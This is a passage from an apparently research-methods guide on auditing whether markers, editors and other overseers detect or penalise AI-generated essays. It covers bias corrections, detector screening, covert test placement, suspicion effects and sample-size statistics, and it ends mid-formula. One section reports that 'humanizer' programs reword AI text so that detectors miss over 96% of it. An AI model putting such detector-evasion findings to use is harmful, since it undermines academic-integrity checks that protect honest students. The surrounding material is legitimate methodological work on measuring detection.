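Here q is the average quality of the essays, t is the pass mark, and σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the human and AI essays. The marker's bias, b, is the number of marks she adds to AI essays, and is negative if she takes marks off. The function Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. If q never varies, a low pass rate for AI essays could come from b or from σ_A, and the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

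Now suppose the researcher adds a case study to half the essays of each kind, which makes them five marks better. The averages and standard deviations are otherwise as before, the pass mark is 70, and this marker does take two marks off AI essays. The pass rates would be:

| | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Without the case study | 15.9% | 0.8% |
| With the case study | 30.9% | 8.1% |

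After conversion with z, adding the case study moves the human essays from −1.0 to −0.5 and the AI essays from −2.4 to −1.4. The same improvement moved the AI essays twice as far, so their standard deviation must be half that of the human essays. Without the case study, the AI essays were 2.4 AI standard deviations below the pass mark, which equals 1.2 human standard deviations. The human essays were only 1.0 below. The gap of 0.2 human standard deviations, or two marks, is the marker's bias. In practice, researchers estimate all this in one step with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups.

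The method assumes that overseers approve any work above a fixed standard, and that the uncontrolled part of quality follows a known curve, normally the bell curve. It also assumes that the added feature is worth the same in both groups, which is doubtful for some features. A personal anecdote might help a human essay but make an AI one seem fake, and correcting the spelling can't improve a text without mistakes. Researchers can check this assumption by varying several features, because if it holds, the ratio of a feature's effect on AI essays to its effect on human essays should be the same for every feature. Neumark ran simulations that broke the assumption in one particular way. The method's estimates still showed no bias where there was none, and where there was bias, they had the right direction but the wrong size.

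Neumark could apply the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because their résumés varied in quality. The raw gap was about 3 percentage points. The corrected estimates of the effect of employers' lower valuation of Black applicants ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the sample and the controls, which suggests that differences in spread had hidden part of the effect. But the standard error rose from about 0.6 points to about 4, so an audit that relies on this correction needs far more texts.

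*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) re-analysed ten studies in this way. The housing findings held up, but just over half of the job estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of these changes may reflect lower precision rather than an absence of discrimination.

Neumark and Rich add that the bias would not arise if the fictitious applicants reproduced the range of real ones. For essays, this would mean drawing the human items at random from real scripts and producing the AI items as students would. The pass rates would then be the ones students face, though a difference between them still wouldn't prove that the marker was biased.

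### Contaminated controls

Some of the students who wrote those real scripts may have used AI. Suppose a share c of the "human" items is really AI-made, and overseers treat these like any other AI items. Then:

observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If AI wrote some of the supposedly human essays, the measured difference shrinks because the study partly compares AI essays with other AI essays. For example, if AI essays truly earn six marks more than human ones and a quarter of the controls were written by AI, the measured gap will be 4.5 marks.

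Contamination also makes overseers look worse at detection than they are. The earlier marker with a d′ of 0.76 flags 30% of AI essays and 10% of human ones. If a fifth of the supposedly human essays are AI-made, she will flag 14% of that group, and her d′ will appear to fall to 0.56. Three in seven of her apparent false alarms will be AI essays that she flagged correctly.

In the applications Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that the software judged to be mostly AI-written, although the programme made applicants sign a statement that they had not used AI. In the two previous years, applicants who used AI used it for an average of 2.32 of their five essays. At that rate, about a quarter of the 2025 essays would be AI-written. If a researcher knows the share c of supposedly human essays that are AI-written, they can correct for it by dividing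 the observed difference by (1 − c), but it is better to keep c near zero.

The safest human texts are those written before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The researcher still needs to check them, because Desai and colleagues found AI-written summaries attached to older web texts, as well as machine-translated spam. The course may also have changed its questions, and a date in the text can reveal an essay's age, so the researcher may have to update details in both versions.

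A less obvious problem with old essays is that markers will see them beside newer ones. Isley and colleagues found that the grammar, style and clarity of applicants' essays improved sharply after ChatGPT appeared. A genuine essay from 2021 may now look poor by comparison and get a lower mark than it would have received at the time.

Watching people write is also reliable, but slow. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science graduate students and academics write the 50 stories in their study in person, because they feared that online recruits would use AI. Volunteers like these are rarely the people whose work an overseer reads. An essay written in a supervised room also differs from one a student worked on at home for a week.

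### Screening with detection software

Detection software lets researchers use large numbers of current texts. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors, counting a text as AI-generated if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, Originality flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. RoBERTa, a free program, flagged 95%, which makes it useless for this purpose. Depending on which AI model wrote the passages, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them, GPTZero 0.3% to 2.9%, and Originality 2.7% to 37%.

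Jabarian and Imas expected these figures to date. Several teams have tested Pangram since, including a small check in *Synthetic Sources* (2026) that found no errors by either Pangram or GPTZero. The tests used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of AI text:

| Test of Pangram | Older human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7% of same-content versions |
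| *Synthetic Sources* | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Karr and colleagues | 0 of 306 | 3% of new abstracts, 18–36% of polished ones |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% of rewritten abstracts |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | 3% of fully AI-generated texts |

Pangram almost never flags older human writing as AI-made, but the share of AI text it misses varies widely. Those misses matter more when the software is used to remove AI-made essays from a human control group. Suppose a quarter of the essays in a pool are AI-made. If Pangram misses 2.7% of them, screening cuts the AI-made share of the remaining pool to about 0.9%. If it misses 79.8%, as it did for rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer model, the share only falls to 21%.

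Students can also run AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewords it to avoid detection. Pangram performed well against one humanizer in Jabarian and Imas's test, but Karr and colleagues found that Pangram missed more than 96% of AI texts reworded by a different one. The AI essays that screening misses may therefore be the ones students worked hardest to disguise.

Screening can also change the mix of human texts. Among abstracts published from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Such gaps seem more likely to reflect greater use of AI in theology and political science, because Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in those two fields. Karr and colleagues instead take the gaps as evidence that detectors behave unevenly across fields. Either way, discarding the flagged texts would remove about a quarter of the theology abstracts and hardly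 any of the chemistry ones, so researchers should replace each discarded text with one from the same field.

A stricter detector setting catches more AI-written essays but also wrongly flags more human-written ones. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's low-confidence and "mixed" results as AI, its false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Markers are also most likely to misjudge human-written essays that resemble AI, so removing those essays from the study makes the markers' false-positive rate look too low.

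Cost is a minor concern. Desai and colleagues report that screening 1,000 documents costs $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose AI model that did about as well.

### Choosing the model and the prompt

The instructions given to the AI can make its text easier or harder to detect. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for Wikipedia text, specific tasks such as summarising tend to produce more human-like writing than general requests for an article. An audit that uses only general requests will therefore probably overestimate how easily overseers detect AI. The researcher can get more realistic items by asking students how they use AI, or by paying a few of them to produce essays with it.

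Using several models and prompts to produce the AI versions is better than using one. Essays from a single prompt may share an opening or a structure, and a marker who notices it in one essay will then notice it in the others. When the aim is to compare models, though, the prompt should stay the same, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's study of 23 model versions from three companies.

That study shows how suddenly results for one model can stop applying to the next. The researchers trained detectors on a company's earlier models and tested them on its next one, setting each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 new versions. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, although they had caught more than 99% for the Meta model just before it. Detectors trained on newer models could also fail on older ones. Those trained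 on the GPT-5.6 models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

These detectors were programs, and human markers may rely on cues that are more likely to survive a change of model, such as vague examples or invented references. But a marker who has learned one model's favourite words could lose that advantage as soon as students switch to another. An audit's age in months is a poor guide to whether its result still holds, because the detectors failed at a few particular model releases rather than declining steadily.

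Vocabulary may be a better guide. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the more two models differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one model's text did on the other's. A researcher who has kept the original items and prompts can have a new model answer the same questions and compare its word frequencies with the old model's. The comparison takes an afternoon and doesn't require overseers, and a large shift would be a good reason to run the audit again.

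## Placing the work in an overseer's ordinary queue

Test essays have to reach the marker in the same way as any others, and each must appear to come from a student. In an anonymous exam, a candidate number may be enough. Coursework is harder, because a tutor who has taught the same twenty students since September will notice an unfamiliar name. The researcher can avoid this by asking real students to submit test essays under their own names, as long as the university keeps the marks off their records.

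How much background a fictitious sender needs depends on what recipients normally expect. For *Testing for Discrimination against Lesbians of Different Marital Status*, Weichselbaumer (2013) sent fictitious applications for office jobs in Munich and Berlin. German employers expect a lot of paperwork, so each application included a photograph, a fake school report and a fake certificate of apprenticeship. Someone writing to a legislator needs only a name, a plausible address and a working email account. Free email services often restrict bulk sending, but a newly registered domain may look odd to anyone who checks it.

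The items should also arrive by the usual route and at believable times. Twenty essays uploaded within a minute, or a file with the researcher's name in its properties, could expose the study. Using a script to assign and send the items is safer than doing it by hand, because people make mistakes and may drift away from random assignment. A trial run sent to the research team will catch most errors.

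At a university, at least one person in the exams office has to know about the audit. That person can create the fictitious candidates, delete their marks afterwards, and stop any misconduct case before a panel meets. The head of department is better left out, since he might drop a hint or check the marking more carefully than usual. Whoever allocates scripts to markers shouldn't know which ones are AI-generated. The researcher also has to undo the effects of the audit quickly. Weichselbaumer cancelled every interview within a day of the invitation, and a researcher auditing a journal could likewise withdraw each paper as soon as the editor had decided on it.

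Researchers can audit legislators' offices or a web forum without inside help, but then they may not be able to find out what happened to an item that got no response.

### Items that no person reads

Software may stop an item before any overseer sees it. Suppose a researcher sends 100 AI-generated letters and 100 human-written ones to legislators' offices. Spam filters stop 20 of the AI letters and 4 of the human ones, and staff answer half of what reaches them. The AI letters get 40 replies and the human letters get 48. The staff treated both kinds of letter identically, but the filters created an eight-point gap in reply rates that looks like staff bias.

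Filters can also make overseers look more perceptive than they are. If a forum's software removes 40 of 100 AI-generated posts and the moderators remove 6 of the other 60, the forum has removed 46% of the posts, but the moderators have removed only 10% of those they saw. That 10% may understate how well the moderators would have done with the full set, because the 60 surviving posts were the ones the software rated least suspicious.

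The researcher therefore needs to record whether each item reached a person and what that person did with it. Weichselbaumer dropped applications that bounced and those where the company asked for the details again in an online form. Dropping items does little harm if the losses are unrelated to who the applicant is, but it would do a great deal of harm if they were caused by a filter designed to stop AI-generated text. An audit should report the outcome for all items sent, which describes the institution, and the outcome for the items people read, which describes the overseers.

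Some marking systems display a detector's score next to the essay. If the marker then flags the essay, the researcher can't tell how much the marker relied on the score. The university could hide the scores during the audit, or the researcher could record them and compare flagged and unflagged essays with similar scores.

### One item each, or a matched pair

A paired test, or matched design, gives each overseer both versions, while an unmatched design gives each overseer one version chosen at random. Matching yields two results per overseer and compares them, so some overseers being stricter than others doesn't affect the comparison.

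An unmatched design lets the researcher use items that are much more alike. When Weichselbaumer sent several applications to each firm, they needed different names, photographs, schools and layouts. After she switched to one per firm, every firm could receive the same application, from a 30-year-old called Julia Schulz, with only her family status and voluntary work changed. A matched design restricts essays even more. If a human and an AI system write up the same content, the two essays make the same points in the same order, and a marker who received both would report them for copying.

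Matched items can also compete with each other, which Larsen calls "induced competition". Larsen used a computational model to compare the two designs for hiring studies and found that when few others have applied, sending a matched pair can itself change the treated applicant's chance of a callback.

The size of the pool matters. Suppose an editor judges papers on merit but breaks exact ties in favour of human authors. A researcher has an AI paper and a human paper of identical quality, each with an 80% chance of being better than any other paper submitted. If he sends only one of them, it never ties, so the AI paper and the human paper have the same chance of acceptance. If he sends both and exactly one place is left for the two of them, the editor accepts the human paper and rejects the AI paper.

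| Other papers | Places | Gap in acceptance, one paper sent | Gap in acceptance, both sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 points | 33 points |
| 20 | 4 | 0 points | 21 points |
| 200 | 40 | 0 points | 7 points |

The 33-point gap shows that this editor would choose the human paper if she had to choose between the two. But it tells us little about what happens to an ordinary AI paper, which seldom arrives alongside an equally good human one. Papers compete this way only when places are limited, so the effect matters more for journals, conferences and admissions offices than for exam marking, unless the marker grades on a curve.

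Matched items can influence each other in the opposite direction too. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present* (Phillips, 2017) pooled seven earlier experiments that had sent several applications to each vacancy. The experimenters had assigned some qualities of each application at random, independently of the other applications, so Phillips could measure how a stronger application affected its rivals. It raised their response rates by 31% as much as its own. One possible reason is that employers judge a batch as a whole and readvertise the job if the first few applicants look poor.

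This makes matched studies understate discrimination. Each pair has one Black and one white applicant, so any harm that prejudice does to the whole batch falls partly on the white applicant. Phillips estimated that correcting for this would raise measured racial discrimination by 19% on average. He assumed that a feature's effect on rivals is proportional to its effect on the applicant who has it, but found signs that this isn't always true.

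A similar thing could happen in a pile of essays. Suppose a marker takes six marks off an AI essay, and the suspicion it arouses leads her to take one mark off the matched human essay in the same pile. The researcher then measures a gap of five marks instead of six.

Phillips proposes sending one item to each recipient, or sending several and assigning the treatment to each one independently. For essays, the researcher would toss a coin for each of the two test essays in a pile, so that some markers get two AI essays, some get two human ones and some get one of each. Both kinds of essay are then paired with an AI essay half the time. Human essays lose half a mark on average and AI essays lose six and a half, so the measured gap matches the true gap of six. The researcher can also measure the spillover directly, by comparing human essays paired with an AI essay to those paired with another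 human one.

### When recipients suspect a study

All of this can happen while the overseer believes every item is genuine. If she begins to suspect a study, her behaviour may change in ways that are harder to correct for. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem while piloting a study of whether American mortgage lenders discriminate against same-sex couples (*Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*).

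The researchers collected the public email addresses of 118 loan originators, the staff who help customers get a mortgage. In late 2018 each of them received four enquiries about a week apart, in random order. One came from a male couple, one from a female couple and two from different-sex couples, with the husband writing in one case and the wife in the other. The writers revealed their sexual orientation by mentioning a husband or wife. The researchers counted any reply that a person seemed to have written within two weeks, and ignored automatic ones. The response rates changed a great deal over the four rounds:

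| Enquiry | Different-sex couples | Same-sex couples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 points |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 points |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 points |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 points |

Across all four rounds, after adjustment for the emails' wording and details, same-sex couples were 11.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply. The researchers then removed the emails most likely to have aroused suspicion. When they dropped each lender's second email from a same-sex couple and everything after it, the estimate rose to 15.6 points, though with a wide margin of error. When they also dropped the remaining third-round emails, it rose to 27.2 points. Using only the first email gave a similar but less precise figure. The full design had therefore understated the discrimination by more than half.

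Balfe and colleagues think suspicion first made the lenders more careful to answer same-sex couples and then, by the fourth week, led them to stop answering many emails. They infer this from the pattern of replies, since no lender reported being suspicious. The fourth round fits the theory quite well. Lenders whose fourth email came from a different-sex couple had already heard from both same-sex couples, while the other lenders had heard from only one. The first group had more reason to be suspicious, and its response rate fell much further.

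Part of the drop may have more ordinary explanations. The last emails went out in December, and some lenders may have tired of long enquiries from people who never followed up. Each rate in the table comes from only about 50 to 70 emails, so it could easily be off by more than ten points.

Weichselbaumer has more direct evidence of suspicion. In the first phase of her study, she sent three matched applications to each vacancy in Berlin. She stopped after two companies, both among the first 100, detected the test. One asked whether it was being tested, and the other alerted the job site where it had advertised.

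German employers had particular reasons to be alert. A 2006 anti-discrimination law had led a few people to apply for jobs just so they could sue when rejected, and the press had recently covered a similar experiment with Turkish names. When Weichselbaumer added the three-application data to her later Berlin data, a single lesbian seemed to be 10 percentage points more likely to get a callback than a single heterosexual woman. The advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for the difference in design. She concludes that firms besides those two had probably noticed, and that some wanted to appear friendly to minorities.

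Balfe and colleagues recommend sending each recipient one item, or at most one of each kind. They would consider sending three or four only if recipients often get similar messages and the items are clearly different, are spaced well apart in time, and don't compete with each other. An exam marker with a pile of scripts on the same question easily meets the first condition, which is one reason audits of markers can include more items per person than audits of legislators' offices.

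A lender's suspicion is only a nuisance to the researcher, but a marker's suspicion may be what the researcher wants to measure. She may suspect that an essay is AI-generated, which is the result of interest, or that it was planted, which is not. A comment such as "something odd about this one" could mean either. The questions after the audit should therefore ask separately whether she thought a machine had written any of the essays and whether she thought she was being tested. Researchers can then check whether the results change when they exclude markers who guessed they were being tested.

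### How common the AI items should be

Suppose two essays in a pile of forty are AI-generated, which is 5%. A marker who flags 70% of AI essays and 10% of human ones will on average flag 1.4 AI essays and 3.8 human ones. Only about 27% of her flags are correct, although she is quite good at telling the essays apart. With the same marker and 1,000 essays, the results depend on the share of AI essays like this:

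| Share that is AI-generated | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

An audit in which half the essays are AI-generated might find that 88% of flags are correct. If only 5% of a university's essays are AI-generated, relying on that figure would lead it to greatly overestimate how many of the accusations it receives are correct. This part of the problem is easy to fix, because anyone who knows the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can recalculate the percentage of correct flags for a different proportion of AI-generated essays.

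But the hit rate may depend on the share. The evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

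There seem to be at least two causes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image. They also become less willing to say that a target is present, which lowers both their hits and their false alarms. The first cause probably matters less to a marker than to a baggage screener, because a marker has to read the whole essay anyway. The second could easily apply to reading. But marking an essay doesn't involve searching for a hidden object, and the size of the effect for AI-generated text remains a guess.

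Suppose the marker with 70% hits and 10% false alarms becomes more cautious because AI essays are rare, and her hit rate falls to 50%. If she is still as good at telling AI essays from human ones, her false-alarm rate falls to about 3.5%. With 5% AI essays, 43% of her flags would now be correct, up from 27%. She misses half the AI essays, but her caution is arguably sensible where most students are honest and an accusation is serious.

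Experiments where half the texts are AI-generated may therefore overstate how many AI items an overseer would flag at work. An audit should keep the share of AI items close to what overseers normally see, which means adding few items to each pile and recruiting more overseers. The researcher also has to count the AI-generated work already in the pile. Probably about a quarter of the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied were AI-generated, so adding two more to a pile of forty would have changed the share little.

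The psychological effect of prevalence depends on how common the marker thinks AI essays are. She may have little idea, since few markers ever learn whether their suspicions were right. Asking her for an estimate after the audit is worthwhile.

### Telling staff that tests are coming

Some workplaces routinely test their staff covertly, with the staff's knowledge. Forensic laboratories have long used proficiency tests, in which an analyst examines a sample whose correct result the organisers know. The analyst can usually tell that it is a test and may take more care than normal. In a blind proficiency test, the laboratory's quality staff prepare a mock case, with the packaging and paperwork of a real one, and submit it among the evidence from the police. Analysts know that the laboratory does this but not which cases are mock. The Houston Forensic Science Center runs such a programme. A blind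 test covers the whole process, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report, but making a mock case convincing takes more work and often requires help from the police.

Airport X-ray software can test screeners by adding an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's real bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and a message then tells her that the threat was a test image or that she missed one. Real bombs are far too rare to measure how well a screener finds them, but test images can provide a hit rate for each person. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in baggage checks and cancer screening well below 1%.

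A mock forensic case probably changes an analyst's work very little, because it is one of many cases and she may not hear the result for weeks. Test images make threats seem more common and tell the screener immediately how she did, and laboratory evidence suggests that this combination changes how people search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people missing rare targets, including making them search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but it also increased false alarms, so people may have become more willing to say "target" without getting better at seeing one.

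Inserted tests don't always help, even as training. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials, known targets placed among the ordinary images, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

A programme of test images also doesn't guarantee that screeners will catch a real smuggler. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests, in which government agents posed as passengers at American airports. The rarity of threats can't explain all of those misses, because the agents were trying to get past security and could choose their methods. Similarly, a marker who catches plain chatbot answers might miss answers that a student has taken trouble to disguise.

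A university that wanted to copy these programmes could tell its markers in September that a few scripts during the year will be tests. It could hold back the results until the end of the year, because feedback after each script would train the markers. It could also let markers report any script they believe to be a test, an idea from quality control. The university could then count how many planted scripts markers recognised and how often they mistook a real student's work for a plant. It would need to replace the planted scripts regularly, since markers talk to each other and would soon recognise reused ones.

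Whether advance notice alone makes people more vigilant is less clear. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations about how often targets appear affect searching differently when people form them from experience than when someone tells them. A marker who hears about the tests in September and then sees nothing unusual for two months may well go back to her old habits.

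German personnel managers in Weichselbaumer's study had in effect received advance notice from the newspapers, but the later, one-application version of her experiment still found discrimination in Munich, where both lesbian applicants did 11 to 12 percentage points worse than the single heterosexual woman. She suggests that employers changed their behaviour only when a matched set of applications showed them that a test was under way. If overseers react the same way, advance notice may do little harm to an audit whose items are hard to spot, but a lot of harm to one that sends obvious pairs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the managers had read about experiments in general and nobody had told them that their own firm would be in one.

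The wording of the notice probably matters as much as its existence. A marker told that some scripts will be "quality checks" has a reason to mark carefully, but if she is told that some will be AI-generated, as organisers of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR told their reviewers, she also has a reason to look for AI in every script. The more specific notice may be fairer to her, but it brings the audit closer to an experiment in blind judging and could arouse the kind of suspicion that Zhu and Molnar measured.

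An institution with enough overseers can measure the effect of advance notice. It could randomly assign markers to be told nothing, that some scripts will be tests, or that some will be AI-generated, and then put the same items in all their piles. Comparing hits and false alarms across the groups would show whether notice makes markers read more closely or only makes them readier to accuse. It would be better to assign whole departments than individual markers, because markers who share an office may tell each other what they were told.

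## Sample size and statistical analysis

Suppose a researcher sends one human essay and one AI essay to each of 200 markers, who pass 70% of the human essays and 62% of the AI ones. Whether that gap is more than luck depends on how often a marker passed one essay and failed the other, which the two percentages don't show.

### Pairs that split

The full results might look like this:

| | AI essay passes | AI essay fails |
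|---|---|---|
| Human essay passes | 110 | 30 |
| Human essay fails | 14 | 46 |

In 156 of the pairs the marker treated both essays alike, so those pairs say nothing about which kind she favours. The other 44 pairs split. If origin made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the splits are from even:

χ² = (30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.8

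A value this large would occur by chance about 16 times in 1,000. The gap in pass rates is (30 − 14) / 200, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 14.4. So the markers probably favour the human essays, but the size of that preference is very uncertain.

Statistical software offers several versions of the test. The exact version calculates the chance that 44 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14, which is 2.3%. The mid-p version gives splits of exactly 30 to 14 half weight and produces 1.6%, as does the chi-square formula. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), found the exact one too cautious, and recommended the mid-p version as a compromise for small and moderate samples.

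Logistic regression with fixed effects, which gives each overseer her own baseline, can give misleading results with paired data, and Lahey and Beasley (2018) warn against it in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*. It drops every overseer who treated her items alike. Here it would use only the 44 split pairs and put the odds of passing at 2.1 times as high for human essays (30/14), while the odds ratio from the overall pass rates is only 1.4. McNemar's test also uses only the split pairs to calculate significance, but the 8-point gap in pass rates is calculated from all 200 pairs.

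### One item per overseer

If 400 markers had each graded one essay, with the same pass rates of 70% and 62%, the chi-square would be only 2.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Differences in how strictly the markers graded would then add noise.

To plan an unpaired audit, the researcher chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if that gap is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of items in each arm is about:

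n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected pass or reply rates. In a field experiment, American state legislators answered 15.4% of AI-generated letters and 17.3% of human-written ones. Detecting that 1.9-point gap takes about 5,900 letters per arm. Detecting a drop from 17.3% to 12.3% would take about 790 per arm, and a drop to 7.3% about 170. Because the gap is squared in the formula, halving it roughly quadruples the number of letters needed.

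A paired audit needs fewer items than an unpaired one if concordance, the share of overseers who give both items the same response, is high enough. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2018), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, calculated how many overseers are needed to detect a five-point gap with 90% power. A paired audit needs 603 overseers if concordance is 85%, 1,035 if it is 75%, and 2,305 if it is 55%. An unpaired audit needs at most 2,100 overseers per arm, and fewer when the pass rate is far from 50%. Below 50% concordance, the unpaired design always needs fewer items.

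Most hiring audits have high concordance because most employers call neither tester back. In Vuolo and colleagues' audit, pairs of testers applied to 300 employers, and one tester in each pair had a record of a misdemeanour arrest. Employers called both testers back in 60 cases and neither in 174, so concordance was 78%. They called back only the tester without a record in 39 cases and only the tester with a record in 27. This four-point gap was not statistically significant even with 300 pairs (McNemar's chi-square = 2.2).

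Paired audits also need fewer overseers. An audit that needs 1,000 items per arm can use 1,000 overseers with pairs instead of 2,000. Vuolo and colleagues point out that this can decide whether to use pairs when the population is small, as with medical schools. The number of legislators in a country is also limited. But pairs create problems of suspicion and spillover that no sample size can fix.

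Vuolo and colleagues advise filling in the two-by-two table before the study starts, using guesses based on earlier studies or, preferably, a small pilot. They then advise repeating the calculation with higher and lower guesses. For the essay audit above, if the two kinds of split are guessed at 15% and 7%, about 260 markers are needed for 80% power. An unpaired version would need about 1,100.

### Why texts are a sample too

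The 200 pairs of decisions could have come from 200 markers who all read the same two essays. McNemar's test would still be valid, but its result would apply only to those two essays, and the AI essay might just have been weak. To draw conclusions about AI essays in general, the researcher needs a sample of essays as well as a sample of markers.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out the mathematics for designs of this kind. Take m human texts and m AI texts, with the same n overseers reading all of them. If overseers don't differ in how they respond to origin, the variance of the measured gap is roughly:

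variance = 2σ²(text)/m + 2σ²(error)/(mn)

The first variance, σ²(text), is how much texts of the same origin differ in the marks they deserve. The second, σ²(error), is the remaining noise when one marker reads one text. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so with few texts, adding markers cannot reduce the total below the first term.

With a standard deviation of 8 marks between texts and 6 marks of noise, the standard error of the gap, in marks, is:

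| Texts per origin | 5 markers | 20 markers | 100 markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

If 100 markers each read the same 10 human-written and 10 AI-generated texts, an audit produces 2,000 marks. Five markers reading 200 texts of each kind produce the same number, but the second audit is more than four times as precise because it uses more texts. With only 10 texts of each kind, even an audit with unlimited markers would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting a true gap of three marks.

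Researchers often recruit many participants but use too few targets (the people or things that participants judge). Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in one area of psychology whose studies averaged 80 participants and only 12 targets. Simulations in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) show how having too few items can limit power. For one effect in the laboratory, 90 items and about 25 participants gave 80% power, but with 40 items the power never reached 80%, however many participants the researchers added.

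Adding readers helps when a study has few of them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated human ratings of machine-generated text and found that a common design, with three raters and 100 items, usually has too little power. Detecting a small difference took ten or more ratings per item. Judd and colleagues' rule of thumb is to enlarge the smaller sample, unless the other one varies much more.

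Ignoring variation between texts in the analysis is worse than having too few texts. A researcher with 10 texts per origin and 100 markers might run an ordinary t-test on the markers' 100 average gaps. These gaps would be similar because all the markers read the same 20 essays, but the test would count that agreement as strong evidence of a difference. With the figures in the table, the result would be significant about 88% of the time even if human and AI essays were equally good on average and markers had no bias. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that this false-positive rate can approach 100% as participants are added. Tabach's comparisons run the same risk.

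Giving every marker different texts is the most efficient solution. Judd and colleagues show that this always has more power than giving everyone the same texts, if the number of texts each marker reads stays the same. But thirty markers who each read 15 essays would need 450 different essays, which may be too many to write, instead of 15. A compromise is to split the markers into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 essays, for 45 in all.

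Pairing the items also reduces text variance. If a human and an AI system write up the same content, the difficulty of the topic and the strength of the argument affect both versions and cancel out when the researcher compares them. The only text variance left is in how much the two versions differ from one pair to the next. The analysis then has to record which texts are paired.

Résumé researchers had a similar problem with templates. In early studies, they often used no more than about eight and put different names on them by hand. Lahey and Beasley call the result template bias. If employers reject older applicants only when they lack computer skills, and every template lists computer skills, the study will find no age discrimination. Their free program, Resume Randomizer, assembles each résumé from randomly chosen parts, so researchers can estimate the effect of each part separately.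 Researchers can't assemble a convincing essay that way, but they can randomly vary the question, model, prompt and target length.

### Overseers who differ

Marks from the same marker resemble each other, because some markers are strict and others lenient. This is clustering, and its usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation that comes from differences between overseers. Lahey and Beasley give a correction for it:

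corrected sample = simple sample × [1 + (items per overseer − 1) × ICC]

Researchers can estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC) from a pilot, or assume 0.10 to 0.30 without one. For example, a study of advance notice might compare markers who know that tests are coming with markers who don't, with each marker reading ten AI essays. If a calculation that treats the essays as independent gives 300 AI essays per group and the ICC is 0.20, correcting for the ICC raises the number to 840, which means 84 markers per group instead of 30.

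The correction suits comparisons between overseers. When each marker reads both human and AI essays, her strictness cancels out of the gap between the marks for the two kinds, so applying the correction would make the audit larger than necessary. An audit may need to make both kinds of comparison, though. Detecting a change in the gap due to advance notice takes about four times as many items as detecting a gap of the same size, because each group has only half the items and the errors in the two groups' gaps add up.

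A mixed model handles markers and texts together. It treats each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + effect of origin + marker's strictness + marker's own response to AI + quality of the text + noise

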